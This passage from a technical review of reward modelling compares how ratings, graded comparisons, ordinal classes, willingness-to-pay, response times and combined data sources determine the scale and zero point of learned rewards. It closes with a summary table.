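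These gains don't show that the zero point was useful. Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the zero point cancels in that comparison. It also cancels in the other two tests, best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. The anchored models may have done better because they learned from a strong judge as well as from the comparisons. The noise estimates did help in best-of-$n$, where lowering the scores of noisier answers led to better selections.

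### Ratings

People can supply the standard themselves by rating each answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares ratings with preferences unusually directly. Annotators first rated both answers to a prompt from 0 to 4, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

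Comparisons can capture differences that a five-point rating scale is too coarse to record. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But a comparison can come out the same whether the two answers are equally good or equally bad, so ratings are needed to distinguish these cases.

The graded comparisons were noisy as well. The raw grades scored 0.489 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair, and dropping pairs on which even these differed widely, raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average grade was near zero raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the dataset's helpfulness ratings. Most of this improvement came from discarding grades that disagreed, so we can learn little from it about how reliably an individual can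 judge the strength of a preference.

Wang and colleagues then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each format. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. A model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5, and weighting "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better" raised this to 92.7. They conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. That holds for ranking answers to one prompt, which is all RewardBench tests. For filtering, they recommend the model trained on ratings, because developers can apply an absolute threshold to its scores.

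Their best model learned from the ratings first and the graded comparisons afterwards, and scored 94.1 after a final adjustment to its weights. But the scores it gave the benchmark's answers ran from −33.5 to 2.7, even though it had first learned to predict ratings from 0 to 4. The second stage used a loss that doesn't penalise a wrong level, so nothing kept the scores on the original scale. To keep the zero point, a developer has to train on both kinds of label at once, as Fang and colleagues do by adding the two losses.

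Ratings also depend on who gives them. If every annotator rates a random mix of prompts, strict and lenient annotators roughly balance out. But if doctors rate the medical answers and are a point stricter than the people who rate the poems, the model learns to score medical answers a point too low relative to poems. Having some annotators rate both kinds of answer would reveal the difference in strictness, but a doctor who is stricter only about medicine would still cause the same error.

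### Categories without equal steps

The squared-error loss for ratings treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which nobody has established. Ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no fixed spacing, avoids this assumption. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used it to learn from users' follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these messages into four classes: rejecting the answer, correcting an error, engaging positively, and expressing satisfaction. This produced 186,000 labelled answers without new annotation.

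For each answer, the reward model estimates the probability that the reaction falls above each of the three boundaries between classes. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Training makes no assumption about the spacing between classes, but the score treats them as equally spaced. An answer certain to get positive engagement therefore scores 3, as does one with a 50% chance of a correction and a 50% chance of explicit satisfaction.

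The boundaries provide a zero point tied to something real, such as whether the user had to correct a mistake. But in a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% contained no verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some verdicts were also unfair, because users complained when a model rightly refused a request. Without corrections to just 572 such labels, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on prompts where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

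The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on RewardBench, below the 95.1 of the best model trained on comparisons. On a harder test designed to expose biases towards style and length, it scored 69.7, while the best of the others scored 62.8. Peng and colleagues also report that its scores predicted much better, across different conversations, whether a user would react well. A zero point should help with this kind of test, although the test closely resembles the model's own training task. If people correct code more readily than poems, a model could do well on the test by scoring all code lower.

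A limited range of scores doesn't fix the zero point by itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that gives each answer a probability distribution over whole-number scores from 1 to 9. Its comparison loss depends on the chance that the preferred answer's score is higher, so scores of 7 and 5 satisfy it perfectly, and so do scores of 4 and 2. To fix the level, the method adds labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which correspond to scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9.

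Experts picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained without quality labels still generally scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below. The scores are based on the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, so this rough zero point presumably came from earlier training on text that contains ratings. Training with the labels moved the good answers into the 7–9 range and the bad ones into 1–3. Average accuracy on four benchmarks changed by only −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the model's size. The paper suggests that the labels were noisy, because an AI model assigned them with only simple manual correction.

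### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum fix the scale but not the zero point. They asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers produced the dataset of more than 25,000 pairs, with one labeller for each training pair. The labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer.

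If $w$ is the amount a labeller would pay to replace answer $y$ with $y'$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so the prompt offset cancels, as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss. Willingness to pay therefore doesn't fix the zero point, but it does put the gaps for all prompts on one scale. If a labeller would pay 100 dollars to remove a dangerous medical error and 20 cents to fix a misspelling, the first improvement counts 500 times as much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, the model that maximises this reward is always the one the developer most prefers among those that training can produce.

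The proof assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller and that the labeller's dollar amounts match the developer's values. But the labeller isn't the patient who would act on the medical answer, and a labeller who doesn't know which of two doses is safe can't name a sensible price for the safer one.

Labellers paid no real money, so their answers may show hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference. If labellers overstated every amount by the same factor, only the unit would change, but if they overstated the value of medical accuracy more than that of good spelling, the trade-off between the two would be wrong.

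Labellers also use the money scale differently. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify the adjustment with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by one positive number changes nothing, but the theorem requires the same factor for every prompt. If one labeller got the medical questions and another the poems, the adjustment would make an average improvement to a medical answer count about as much as an average improvement to a poem.

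### Does willingness to pay improve training?

Whitfill and Slocum's clearest test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could consider all three and say which model was better overall. In 401 such cases, DPO chose the labeller's preferred model 83.3% of the time, and a version that used the amounts chose it 90.3% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version with amounts was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.

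The test shows that people's amounts for separate prompts are consistent with their overall verdicts, but it can't show that either measures value well. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results were promising, which may make the advantage look larger than it is.

A second experiment replaced the labellers with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. DPO used only which answer scored higher, while the alternative used the exact gap between the scores. By the end, the alternative had improved average reward about 50% more than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. This is close to a best case, because the simulated gaps contained no human error.

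With the real amounts, the difference was much smaller:

| Measure | DPO | With willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
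| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is consistent with the amounts moving effort from style to substance. But neither model did much better than guessing, which would rank half the pairs correctly. The results also depended heavily on the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a tenth of the usual weight, the version with amounts ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO ranked 50.0%. At two and a half times the usual weight, both ranked 34.0% correctly, which is worse than guessing. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a relative gain of about 55%, but both models lost more than 94% of the time.

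Whitfill and Slocum offer two further checks, but both are weaker than they look. They found that the amounts cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic curve, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in judging a single pair, and doesn't restrict how gaps vary between pairs. They also found that training on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO did. But that training minimises exactly this error, so it would probably have an advantage even if the amounts were mostly noise.

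### How long people take to choose

Other signals of preference strength, such as response time, can be collected without extra effort. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but they also differ in speed, and long answers take longer to read. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one annotator. It uses only the order of the times, so it needs no formula for converting seconds into reward.

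Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the end. It then fits reward gaps that make this ranking likely. The chance that an entry comes next in the ranking is the exponential of its gap divided by the sum of the exponentials of the gaps for all entries still to be placed.

An annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. If both reward gaps are 1.1, the observed ranking has a probability of 32%. If the gap is 1.7 for the faster choice and 0.5 for the slower one, the probability rises to 42%. The Bradley–Terry loss, however, is lower for the equal gaps, which give the two choices a joint probability of 56% instead of 53%. When a group contains only one comparison, the ranking loss and the Bradley–Terry loss are identical.

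Response times don't fix the zero point, because the dummy entry marks a gap of zero between scores, not a score of zero. A sufficiently rich ranking of gaps determines the scores up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. If a group includes several prompts, its ranking also provides information about how gaps compare across those prompts. That information is accurate only if response speed tracks preference strength equally well for different prompts, such as one asking for a proof and one asking for a joke.

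In simulations where response times depended on the reward gap, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training while using only 61% to 83% as much data. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref. The MultiPref annotators also gave reasons and graded separate qualities, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

Agreement among MultiPref's four annotators worked much better as a signal of strength, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement is another form of choice rate, and annotators can agree as much about a misspelling as about a dangerous error. Their labels of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Even random rankings improved accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs, so some of the benefit on that test comes from the training method rather than from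 information about strength.

### Combining sources

The extra data can come from more than one source. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources rules out some reward functions that the other allows, the two together leave strictly less ambiguity than either alone, because a reward function has to fit both.

In the earlier example, people would rate the Ramaphosa answer 4, the Zuma answer 0, and the two poems 3 and 2. Noisy comparisons reveal the gap within each pair but not the level of any score, so we also need a rating for one item in each pair. If the Ramaphosa answer is rated 4 and the better poem 3, the gaps of 4 and 1 put the other two scores at 4 − 4 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2. But the comparisons measure gaps in units of the labellers' noise, so we need one more rating, say of the Zuma answer, to convert these units into rating points. After that, one rating per prompt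 is enough, provided that labellers are equally consistent on every prompt.

Skalse and colleagues caution that most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward, and that combining such sources adds little information. For example, if developers already had unlimited noisy comparisons of whole trips by the delivery van, they would learn nothing more about the reward by watching a skilled but imperfect driver whose mistakes follow a similar noise model. Even the exact total reward for every trip wouldn't determine the reward for each step, because potential shaping can move reward between steps without changing the total.

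The theorem also assumes that all the data reflect one reward function. If the comparisons come from labellers who like short answers and the ratings come from users who want detail, there may be no reward function that fits both.

### How many scores are enough?

In voting theory, *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies how few numerical questions are needed to make up for the information missing from rankings. Each voter ranks all $m$ options and is then asked for the numerical values of some of them. The paper proves that on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions per voter is enough to keep the distortion (the best possible total value divided by the winner's total value) below a constant, however many options there are.

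The method uses binary search. Suppose a voter ranks 16 options and values the favourite at 1. To find the options worth at least half as much, we first ask for the value of the eighth, which is 0.3. We then ask about the fourth, which is 0.6, the sixth, which is 0.4, and the fifth, which is 0.55. After these four questions, we know that the top five are all worth between 0.5 and 1, so counting each as 0.5 is wrong by at most a factor of two. We then search for the options worth at least a quarter, an eighth and so on. With $m$ options, each search takes about $\log m$ questions, and about $\log m$ searches cover every value large enough to matter.

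Fewer questions might be enough. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that order $\log m$ questions suffice, and *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that no deterministic method can succeed with fewer.

Zhao and colleagues apply the result to language models, with prompts as voters and answering strategies as options, and conclude that a little cardinal data helps a lot. For $m = 100$ strategies, $\log^2 m$ is about 44 (using base 2 and ignoring the constant factor), while there are 4,950 pairs to compare. But the original result counts questions per voter, which here means per prompt, so 10,000 prompts would require about 440,000 numerical judgements. A reward model could learn from a sample of prompts and generalise to the rest, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

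Amanatidis and colleagues show that the answers can be inexact, as long as each is within a constant factor of the truth. They also allow an easier kind of question, provided each voter's values add up to one. An example is whether A is at least twice as good as B. Unlike an ordinary comparison, this question depends on the zero point. The answer is yes for scores of 3 and 1, but no if 10 is added to both. Labellers can answer only if they already have a zero in mind, and the theorem assumes that they do. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) is more cautious, calling value elicitation inherently error-prone and treating the answers as predictions that may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest flagging especially poor answers or recording the size of a preference, but regard how to design and calibrate such questions as an open problem.

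The table lists what unlimited data of each kind would determine if its assumptions held.

| Data | Order | Gaps within a prompt | Common scale across prompts | Zero point | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons | Yes | No | No | No | Labellers never err |
| Noisy comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in units of noise | No | Known link function, equal consistency on every prompt |
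| Two anchors per answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, in units of the distance between thresholds | Yes | Thresholds mean the same for every prompt |
| Ratings | Yes, apart from ties | Yes | Yes, in rating points | Yes | Equal steps, equal strictness on every prompt |
| Ordered categories | Yes, if noise separates answers in the same class | Only with a known noise curve | Only with a known noise curve | Yes, at a boundary between classes | Boundaries mean the same for every prompt |
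| Willingness to pay | Yes | Yes | Yes, in money | No | Stated amounts measure value |
| Choices with response times | Yes | Yes, if the ranking of gaps is rich enough | Yes, if groups of judgements span prompts | No | Faster choices mean larger gaps |
| Noisy comparisons plus one rating per prompt and one extra | Yes | Yes | Yes, in rating points | Yes | Both sources reflect the same reward, with equal consistency and strictness on every prompt |
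| Direct questions about value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labellers have a common unit and zero in mind |
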